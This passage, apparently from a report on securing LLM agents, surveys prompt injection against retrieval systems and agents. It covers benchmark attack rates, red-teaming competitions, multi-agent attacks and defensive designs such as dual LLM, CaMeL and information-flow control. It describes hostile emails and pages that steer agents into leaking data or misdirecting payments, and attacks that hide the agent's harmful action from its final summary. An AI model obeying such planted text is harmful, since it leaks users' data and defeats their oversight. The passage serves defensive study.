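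The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the second model makes few enough mistakes. Even then, there is some chance of selecting a hostile passage, though it shrinks towards zero as the number of passages grows. The second model was about 91% accurate on a standard test but only 70% on a deliberately difficult one, and an attacker can look for texts that it misjudges. A false detail that contradicts nothing, such as an extra phone number for a bank, may also get through.

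Researchers are still looking for certified ways to combine passages, including in *RAGSentinel* (2026). *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines numerical representations of the passages' meaning and reports attack success as low as 1% against PoisonedRAG. Its certificate limits how far hostile passages can shift the combined representation, but it does not guarantee a correct answer, since two passages that differ only in a bank account number have almost the same representation.

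## One model attacked in different settings

RobustRAG's certificate assumes that the model has no tools a planted instruction could trigger. Agents have such tools, and most of the evidence about attacks on agents is success rates measured in tests. These rates can vary greatly for the same model, depending on the kind of work the agent does.

### Coding, browsing and operating a desktop

Anthropic tests its models as agents in three settings. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands. A browser agent reads web pages and clicks or types on them. A computer-use agent works through a graphical interface by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Anthropic runs some of these tests on the model alone and others with safeguards, such as software that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

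The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. VentureBeat took the coding and computer-use figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that comes with each model. The browser figures are from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Setting | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards |
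|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Computer use, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 80.4% | 7.4% |

The safeguards prevented about nine-tenths of the successful attacks in the browser but only about a quarter in computer use, so a company that had seen only the browser result would badly overestimate its protection on the desktop. The computer-use test may have been small, though. Both of its percentages are multiples of 1/14, which would fit 14 scenarios, with attackers succeeding in 11 without safeguards and 8 with them.

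Anthropic writes separate scenarios for each setting, so the attacks and tasks in the table change along with the tools, and the table is not a controlled experiment. VentureBeat, however, describes the same attack moving from a coding environment to a desktop. Opus 4.6 may resist injections better when it works on code, or the coding attacks may have been weaker. Some later results suggest the attacks were weaker. The agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that 2.09% of adaptive coding attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model. It is more likely that Anthropic made the test harder between the two releases than that the newer model is weaker.

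Percentages from different reports may also measure different things. For Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 7.6% with its old safeguards. The 80.4% reported for Opus 4.6 probably counts scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, because the browser percentages for it and the models listed with it all correspond to whole numbers out of 148. The tenfold difference between 8.0% and 80.4% may therefore reflect a change in what was counted rather than a less secure model. If one attempt in ten succeeds in every scenario, the success rate is 10% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

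The differences between settings have become much smaller in Anthropic's newer models. In computer use with extended thinking (extra reasoning before the model acts) and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In the browser, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 1 of 148 cases without safeguards and in none with them.

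The setting still matters for at least one recent model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work, largely matched the company's bigger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Haiku did worse than two larger Anthropic models, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use.

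Resisting strangers' instructions is also different from refusing a user's harmful requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

### Comparing developers

Gray Swan's benchmark allows a comparison between companies. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks from a public competition with 28 scenarios. Each attack is meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

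| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Attackers given a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so this difference could only have favoured the competitors.

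The selection of the attacks is a bigger problem, because Anthropic kept those that had worked on several of the models in the competition, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5. In the same document, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks like this one can give "a false sense of security". Its own adaptive attacker broke Opus 5 in about a third of the coding scenarios described earlier. Anthropic also says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because competitors had used that model to develop the attacks.

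The choice of model therefore affects severity even when nothing else in the product changes. A developer who replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with Luna more than doubles the attacker's chance of success on this benchmark. A newer model isn't always much safer either, since Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5.

Still, Anthropic has made substantial progress. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and similar models had rates as high as 92%. Here too the successes against Opus 4.5 must have clustered on some targets, since 100 independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 99% of the time.

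### Public competitions

Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves, so developers also pay people to look for new attacks. Security researchers compete for prize money on the Arena, an online platform run by Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one such competition, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which covered malicious code, misinformation, violent or unlawful content, and attacks through images.

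In one successful attack from the challenge, the user of a medical assistant persuaded it over several messages to look up another patient's records. This is the same problem as Ben asking the support assistant for other customers' tickets. The challenge counts the attack as a failure of the model, but in a hospital it would succeed only if the database didn't apply the user's own permissions to the assistant's request.

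The organisers turned submissions into a benchmark. Anthropic stopped reporting results on it in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection, with 41 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool calling. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

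Competitors had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final answer. The 8,648 successes therefore also show a limit of human oversight, since a user who relies on the agent's own summary to notice an attack will miss attacks of this kind.

The 3.2% average is hard to apply to any particular product because it covers 13 models, and competitors may have spent many attempts learning how a scenario worked or reused one trick many times. Some successful attacks also depend heavily on the target. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, but not on any of the closed models.

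Gray Swan held six rounds of its indirect injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The company Reflection, which enters its Beam model in these tests, is also co-sponsoring a three-week public competition against production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model, supplies its tools and carries out its actions. Results on production harnesses would be a better measure of severity, because a harness may or may not prevent the harm when the model obeys the attacker.

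### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 published defences mentioned earlier by adapting their attacks to each one. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best current defences. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

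These results are consistent with the low rates for Anthropic's newest models. The 12 defences included filters and detectors, and a developer can also train the model itself to resist attacks. Anthropic's coding, computer-use and browser tests all use adaptive attackers, but they rely on one company's attempt to imitate what outsiders might do.

Combining defences helps, but it's easy to overestimate how much. Some Anthropic products pair software that checks incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 5% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, 0.25% would get past both. But an attacker who can practise on the product will look for text that both miss, so the real figure could be anywhere up to 5%.

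### What tools add to the risk

Each tool can give attackers another place to put text, give them more attempts, or let a successful attack do more harm. A simple estimate of the expected loss shows how these factors combine:

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times p \times h$$

Here $n$ is the number of hostile texts the agent reads in a month, $p$ is the probability that each one succeeds, and $h$ is the average loss from a success. An attack success rate is an estimate of $p$.

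Suppose an agent that sorts email reads 100 hostile messages a month. Each has a 5% chance of succeeding, and each success costs £20 to put right, so the expected monthly loss is £100. Another agent pays invoices and reads 10 hostile messages a month. Each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and each success costs £20,000, so the expected monthly loss is £1,000. The second agent's expected loss is ten times higher even though attacks on it succeed a tenth as often.

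Giving the email agent a web browser would raise $n$, because anyone who can publish a page could then reach it. Letting it make payments would raise $h$. The measured attack success rate might not change in either case. A success rate after 15 or 200 attempts captures one part of $n$, the attacker's repeated attempts on one target, but leaves out how many hostile texts the agent reads in normal use. Attackers can raise that number with little effort because, as Anthropic points out, a single text planted on a public page can compromise every agent that reads it.

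Security researchers have more information about $p$ than about $n$. Barracuda's phishing emails show that criminals have begun to try injections, and a survey by Brodt and colleagues (2026) found at least 21 documented attacks that went through four or more of the survey's seven stages. These are only the known cases, and to estimate $n$, a company would need to know what share of ordinary pages and emails contains an injection and how skilled the attackers who write them are.

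A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, shows the effect of $h$. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that begin when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found the assistant didn't check whether a click was genuine. Any other browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default, but critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude reads the data silently.

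That one setting changes how severe the flaw is, even though the model stays the same. Prompt injection tests would probably miss it, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. Claude carries out a task the product offers, but for someone who isn't the user.

### Six agents and four defences

Agents that work together read each other's output, so hostile text can also reach them that way. Paul and Nandy (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. One agent retrieves company filings, others run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output, and an orchestrator divides up the work.

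They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 hostile texts for each. An attack succeeded if the agent did something outside its permitted role. They then tested four defences, separately and together:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, with a record of where its contents came from.
- Sanitising checks the format and length of each message and runs a classifier that looks for instructions.
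- Role limits give each agent access only to the tools its role requires.
- Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in the messages.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, by the route they took.

| Defences | User's input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Manipulating the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Message signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
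| Sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Role limits | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Tool outputs were the most dangerous route for attacks, and poisoned documents were the worst case, succeeding 48% of the time. Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The defences add 225 milliseconds to a job that takes 4.8 seconds, and the classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages.

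The experiment is useful for comparing routes, but its absolute numbers are weak evidence about current systems. All three models tested date from 2024. For each kind of attack, Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three, so the 43% isn't the rate for any one model. The 4.2% also doesn't match their table, where the last row averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types in each column (3, 4, 4 and 3).

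The choice of attacks also favoured the defences. Paul and Nandy rewrote failed texts until more of them got past the standing instructions, but they didn't do the same against the four defences. The 31.2% therefore comes from attacks adapted to the system, unlike the 4.2%. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers might do better.

The result for message signing is puzzling because a signature only proves which agent sent a message. That stops outsiders from forging messages, but an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction still has its key and can sign whatever it writes next. Signing could help if the software used the record of origins to reject anything derived from an untrusted document, but then the protection would come from that rule.

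A remaining success rate of 4.2% reduces the threat without removing it, since an attacker who made 17 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Even a measured 0% wouldn't have shown that the threat was gone, because sanitising and anomaly detection both depend on recognising an attack.

The role limits, by contrast, are enforced by the software that controls access to the tools. It blocks any call an agent has no permission to make, and no agent can change those permissions. Even if an attacker dictates everything the retrieval agent writes, that agent still can't run code. The limits therefore pass the test for removal for one harm, direct use of a forbidden tool, if the permissions are correct and the access software has no bug. Paul and Nandy recorded no successful attack of that kind with the limits in place.

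Yet role limits alone lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs only from 43% to 34%, because most didn't need a forbidden tool. The retrieval agent, for example, can ask the orchestrator to have the code agent run something. An agent can also do harm within its own role. In Paul and Nandy's opening example, a planted instruction tells the compliance agent to approve every request, and the orchestrator passes the approval on without checking it. Approving requests is the compliance agent's job, so restricting its tools can't prevent this. The designers would have to keep untrusted text away from the agent making the decision, or stop the rest of the system from acting on its decision alone.

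## Six agent designs that limit what untrusted text can trigger

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't help when the harm comes from a tool the agent needs for its job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. That text must then be unable to trigger a consequential action, which the paper defines as one with negative side effects on the system or its environment. The agent's output must also be safe to pass on, so it can't contain text that would manipulate an agent later or links that carry private data.

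In a commentary with the same title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) takes this to mean that an attacker controls everything a model produces after reading the attacker's text, including its tool calls. The test for removal rests on the same assumption. Several of the designs use one model call to read the hostile text and another to plan the actions. An attacker who also controlled the plan could do anything the tools allow, so these designs pass the test only if ordinary code keeps the attacker's text away from the planning call.

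| Pattern | What the model sees | What it may decide | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but no results | Which action to pick from a fixed list | Only listed actions run, and their results never return to the model. |
| Plan then execute | The request first, tool results later | The tool calls, before it sees any results, and later the values passed to them | No call outside the plan runs. |
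| Map-reduce | One document per call | A short answer about that document | Each call is isolated and has no harmful tools, and its answer must fit a set format. |
| Dual LLM | One model sees the request, another the untrusted text | The first chooses actions, the second only writes text | The first model handles the text by name and never sees it. |
| Code then execute | The request, with separate calls for untrusted text | A whole program, written before any call reads untrusted text | The program runs as written. |
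| Context minimisation | The request first, then only the results | A query, then the wording of the answer | The software deletes the request before the model writes the answer. |

### One hostile email

Suppose Maya buys parts for a manufacturer, and a supplier called Northfield emails her to propose a meeting on Tuesday at ten. She asks her assistant to book the meeting for a time when she is free. The assistant can read her mailbox and calendar, and can send email and meeting invitations. Northfield's email also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to email the other suppliers' quotes to an outside address and to list Maya's other appointments in the note on the invitation.

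An unrestricted agent that follows the hidden text does both. It has to take extra actions to steal the quotes, searching the mailbox and emailing a stranger, but it can leak the appointments just by changing the wording of an invitation that Maya asked for.

In the **action selector** design, the developer writes a list of actions in advance. One action might open a supplier's latest email beside the calendar, with a blank invitation underneath. The model reads Maya's request, picks this action and fills in Northfield's name. The software shows Maya the result without passing it back to the model, so the hidden instructions in the email never reach a model.

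This prevents both thefts if every action on the list is harmless. Even an attacker who dictated the model's choice could only open the wrong screen. Northfield can still mislead Maya herself, for example about the purpose of the meeting. Maya also has to read the email, choose the time and fill in the invitation, which is most of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

**Plan then execute.** The model first writes a plan: read Northfield's latest email, read next week's calendar, and send an invitation to Northfield's address in Maya's contacts. It fills in the invitation's time and note only after reading the email and calendar.

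The order to steal the quotes fails because the plan contains no search for them, so the software refuses the call when the model tries one. The order to leak the appointments works because the model writes the note with both the hostile email and the calendar in its input, and the plan sends that note to Northfield. The recipient is fixed, as in the email summariser that could write only to its owner, but here the recipient is the attacker.

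In the "map" stage of the **map-reduce** design, a separate model call reads each supplier's email, without access to tools or other documents. It returns whether the supplier wants a meeting and at what time, and software rejects any answer that isn't in that format. In the "reduce" stage, ordinary code checks the time against the calendar and sends a standard invitation with no free text.

Both orders fail at the first stage. The model that reads them has no access to quotes or appointments, and it can't pass the orders on because it can return only a yes or no and a time. This prevents both thefts as long as the format check works. Northfield can still choose the time. It also finds out whether Maya is free then, as any supplier with a genuine request would. Maya loses anything that doesn't fit the format, such as an agenda or an answer to a question in the email.

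Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare this kind of reduce stage to RobustRAG, which also combines isolated answers by a fixed rule. They also allow a version in which a second model with tools combines the results. In that version, only the format check stops an instruction from passing between the stages.

**Dual LLM.** Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this design two years before the six patterns appeared. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. For Maya's request, it works as follows:

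1. The privileged model asks for Northfield's latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for the proposed time. The controller gives `VAR1` to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks for a short note, which the controller obtains in the same way and stores as `VAR3`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to invite Northfield at `VAR2` with the note `VAR3`. The controller puts in the actual values and sends the invitation.

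The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. The instruction to steal the quotes fails at the second step because the model that reads it has no tools. The other instruction can still work if the controller also gives the quarantined model the calendar to find a free slot, since the model can then copy the appointments into the note. If the model gets only the email and ordinary code checks the calendar, it has no appointments to copy.

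*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model of dual LLM agents with a fixed plan. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong that the plan then uses. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the output to persuade the user to copy disguised private data into the attacker's website.

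**Code then execute.** The model writes a complete program from Maya's request, before any model reads the email:

```
email = latest_email(supplier="Northfield")
time  = ask_quarantined_model("What time is proposed?", email)
note  = ask_quarantined_model("Write one line on the topic.", email)
if calendar_is_free(time):
    send_invitation(to=contacts["Northfield"], time=time, note=note)
```

The instruction to steal the quotes fails because no line of the program sends them. The instruction to leak the appointments fails because the call that writes the note receives only the email. But the pattern also allows a program that handles the same request by passing the calendar to that call, which could leak it. CaMeL, a version of the pattern from Google DeepMind, therefore also labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before each tool call.

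Northfield still controls the time and the note. The note will appear in Maya's calendar, where a link in it might fool her or a planted instruction might mislead another assistant that reads the calendar later.

**Context minimisation.** The other designs mostly trust the user's request, but the user may be the attacker or may have pasted in hostile text without noticing. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software then deletes the request, so the model writes its reply without seeing the instruction.

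If Maya pasted Northfield's email into the chat, the model would turn it into a calendar query for Tuesday at ten. The software would then drop the email, and the model would write the invitation from the calendar's answer. Dropping the email removes both orders, provided that the model can do nothing but write the query while it can see them. The attacker can still dictate the query, so it must have a fixed form, such as one date and one time, because free text could carry an order into the next step. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prevent this by having the model record the patient's symptoms in a structured form with no open-ended answers.

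### Protecting actions and protecting their arguments

Maya's plan could take the supplier's address from her contacts, but in many requests the address comes from untrusted text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that CaMeL's developers found in Willison's dual LLM design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model reads the notes, and text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

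A tool call consists of an action, such as sending an email, and its arguments, such as the recipient and the text. A fixed plan protects the choice and order of actions but, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) also points out, it may not stop an attacker from manipulating the arguments.

Protecting one argument of a tool call can leave others exposed. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by researchers at NVIDIA, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet of flowers. CaMeL's rule for payments in a standard test accepts a recipient only if the name came from the user, so an attacker can't redirect the money. But the agent may look up the price on the web, where planted text can make it pay Joe too much.

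A designer must therefore apply the test for removal to each argument. In Maya's case, the recipient can come from her contacts and the note can be standard text, but the time has to come from Northfield's email because Maya asked for the meeting that Northfield proposed. Software can reject some bad values, such as a time outside working hours, but no design can stop Northfield from proposing a time it doesn't intend to keep.

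If a plan has branches, untrusted data can also determine which one the agent takes. In a second example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, planted text makes the quarantined model's answer depend on the contents of private notes, and the plan branches on that answer. An attacker who can see which branch the agent took learns one bit of information about the notes.

The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but no rules on tool-call arguments. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. An orchestrator got the data from a database agent, then put the summary into its instruction to a notification agent. Text planted in the database therefore reached the notification agent as part of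 a trusted instruction. The notification agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL (averaged over five models), 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent had crossed from one agent to another by the route that the separate channels block. Nobody adapted the attacks to the defences, so any guarantee comes from the design, not from the 0% result.

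### A file assistant and a coding agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and rate several designs for each on usefulness and security. One application is an assistant that organises files on a computer, for example by moving all tax-related PDFs into one folder. The attacker controls the name or contents of at least one file.

| Design | Usefulness | Security |
|---|---|---|
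| The model can run any system command | It can in principle do every task, but may delete files by accident. | A single hostile file can make it run the attacker's code. |
| The user approves each command | Users have to approve many commands they may not understand. | An attacker can probably disguise a harmful command. |
| Action selector | The developer does most of the work in advance, and the assistant mostly loses its ability to search by meaning. | Planted text has no effect, because the model never sees any files. |
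| Plan then execute | Planning is hard if later commands depend on earlier results. | Permitted commands can still do harm. |
| A controller with one isolated model per file | Some tasks don't divide up this way. | A hostile file affects only how the assistant treats that file. |

The plan-then-execute row is another case of unprotected arguments. A plan to sort tax files needs only a command that finds files and one that moves them, but a planted instruction can make the assistant use those commands to find sensitive files and put copies on a public network drive. Another design uses one isolated model per file. Each model can return only a yes or no, or a category from a set list, and the controller never reads the files. A hostile file can still cause the system to move that file to the wrong folder.

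Another of the ten applications is a coding agent that reads online documentation, installs software packages and submits code. Asking the user to approve sensitive actions removes much of the benefit of automation. It also misses indirect attacks. A hijacked agent could add a reference to a malicious package in the code without downloading the package, and the user might then install it when the program fails to run. Limiting the agent to trusted documentation and code is safer but makes it much less useful.

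The safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider has a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a formal description of the functions the agent can call, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. The agent loses all explanations and examples in ordinary language. The researchers think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. In his commentary, Willison doubts that 30 characters is short enough, and suggests that the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance` might cause havoc ("rm -rf" is a command that deletes files). By the test for removal, Willison is right, because the attacker can choose any name that fits and the agent reads it. The design therefore only reduces the threat, whereas a yes or no would have no room for an instruction.

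### General-purpose agents

All six patterns work by preventing the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is unavoidable for now, because general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns. For an email and calendar assistant, they expect a fixed plan to restrict the assistant little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email contains.

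Xiang and colleagues reply that useful agents often have to change their plans. In one of their examples, an agent needs last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has moved the data from the address in the plan to a new one. An agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed request. In another, a coding agent has to fix failing tests and can't know what to change until it reads the error messages. A plan could include branches for a few expected errors, but nobody can anticipate every error.

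They would let the plan change during the task and have a model judge whether each change is legitimate. To make this model harder to mislead, the software would show it a structured description of the proposed change instead of the raw web page or email. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make easy attacks fail and the rest harder to carry out.

The worst result for fixed plans comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The table gives some of the results, all for GPT-4o except in the last row, where the defence is itself a specially trained version of Meta's Llama.

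| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which updates its rules on tool use during the task | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can revise it | 30% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign, which relies on training alone | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison, two of which completed more than half of the tasks without a defence. But Li and colleagues designed every task so that the agent has to revise its plan and follow a helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. An agent with a fixed plan was therefore almost certain to score zero. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although a real assistant could ask when its plan fails.

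AgentDojo, the most widely used benchmark, has the opposite bias, since only 6 of its 97 tasks need a change of plan. How much these designs limit a real product depends on how many of the product's tasks need one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a performance loss between these extremes on a benchmark of industrial tasks in which an orchestrator delegates to four specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a program for data they haven't seen, although five models are too few to establish a trend. The team also had to add a description of each tool's output format, because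 the planner never sees the output and can't work out the format from it.

There is little direct evidence on adoption. Li and colleagues conclude that almost none of the published defences are ready to deploy, but they base this on test results, not a count of products. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers acknowledging that the need for users to write and update security policies is a practical obstacle.

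The requests that a fixed plan handles worst may also be the most dangerous. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to the agent. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups are small, but the order was generally the same in the other sets of tasks. Maya's request to book a meeting names the action. If she had asked the assistant to deal with whatever Northfield wants, the email would have determined the actions, and the assistant couldn't have planned them without reading it.

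*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a compromise for such requests. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends only short hints to a second agent, which acts on them. Developers can trade security against usefulness by setting how much the hints may contain. In tests on coding and other agent tasks, the design substantially reduced attack success and kept much of the original agent's usefulness, but it offers no formal guarantee. It doesn't remove the threat, because the attacker can influence the hints and the agent that reads them has tools.

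## Tracking where data came from: information-flow control

A fixed plan protects an agent by preventing anything it reads from changing that plan. Information-flow control (IFC) lets the agent change its plan at any point, but limits which actions it can take. Ordinary software records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks that record before every action. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the software refuses any action that an attacker could exploit.

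### Labels and noninterference

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, links the use of IFC in agents to work that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. In an IFC system, every value carries a label that lists who may read it and marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have influenced it. When a program combines two values, the result is untrusted if either value is untrusted, and only people who may read both values may read the result.

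An example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* involves no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the assistant has read both emails, the readers of anything it writes are

$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\}\cap\{\text{Alex, Marco}\}=\{\text{Alex}\}$$

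so the software won't send the reply to Marco without Alex's consent. The participant-aware rule for Bob and Alice would have kept Priya's email away from the model. IFC lets the model read the email and checks the reply instead.

The strongest guarantee of this kind is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. For an agent under attack, it means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the protected actions. If $A(t,u)$ is the list of protected actions that the agent takes on trusted input $t$ and untrusted input $u$, then

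$$A(t,u)=A(t,u')\quad\text{for all } t,u,u'.$$

A system keeps data secret if changing that data can't change anything an outsider sees. Language models are partly random, so a definition for agents has to compare the probabilities of actions instead of the results of single runs.

Noninterference rules out a lot of useful work. An assistant that books a meeting requested by email violates it, even though the user wanted this behavior, because a different email would have led to a different action.

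### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that enforces labels outside the model. Its planner is the software that manages the conversation with the model and handles the model's tool-call requests.

The simplest way to add labels to an agent is to give the whole conversation one label and make it stricter with each tool result. But nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so after the agent reads a single web page, everything the model writes counts as untrusted. The agent then can't make a payment or delete a file for the rest of the task.

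FIDES delays this by hiding data from the model. If a tool returns a value with a stricter label than the conversation, the planner stores the value as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, as in the dual LLM design. The model still sees everything else, so in a list of emails it might see the dates but not the subjects or the text.

The model can still pass a variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, which software enforces as the quarantined model generates its output. The format becomes part of the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. The model can also read a variable directly, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

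Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action:** the call can go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it or the values passed to the tool.
- **Permitted flow:** data can go out only if every recipient may read it.

In the tests, an email had to satisfy only one of the two conditions. A user may want to show a report to someone new, so if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to share it, the software treats the sharing as what the user intended.

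### One request, step by step

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to summarise a confidential cost report, add today's steel price from a trade website, and email the result to her colleague Tom. Only Maya and Tom may read the report. The web page with the price also contains a hidden instruction to send the report to a rival firm.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
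| 1. Maya makes her request. | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone |
| 2. The agent fetches the report, and the planner stores it as `REPORT`. | Trusted, Maya and Tom | Trusted, anyone |
| 3. The agent fetches the web page, and the planner stores it as `PAGE`. | Untrusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| 4. The quarantined model writes a summary from both, and the planner stores it as `SUMMARY`. | Untrusted, Maya and Tom | Trusted, anyone |
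| 5. The model requests an email to Tom containing `SUMMARY`. | – | Trusted, anyone |

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The policy engine allows the email because Tom may read the summary.

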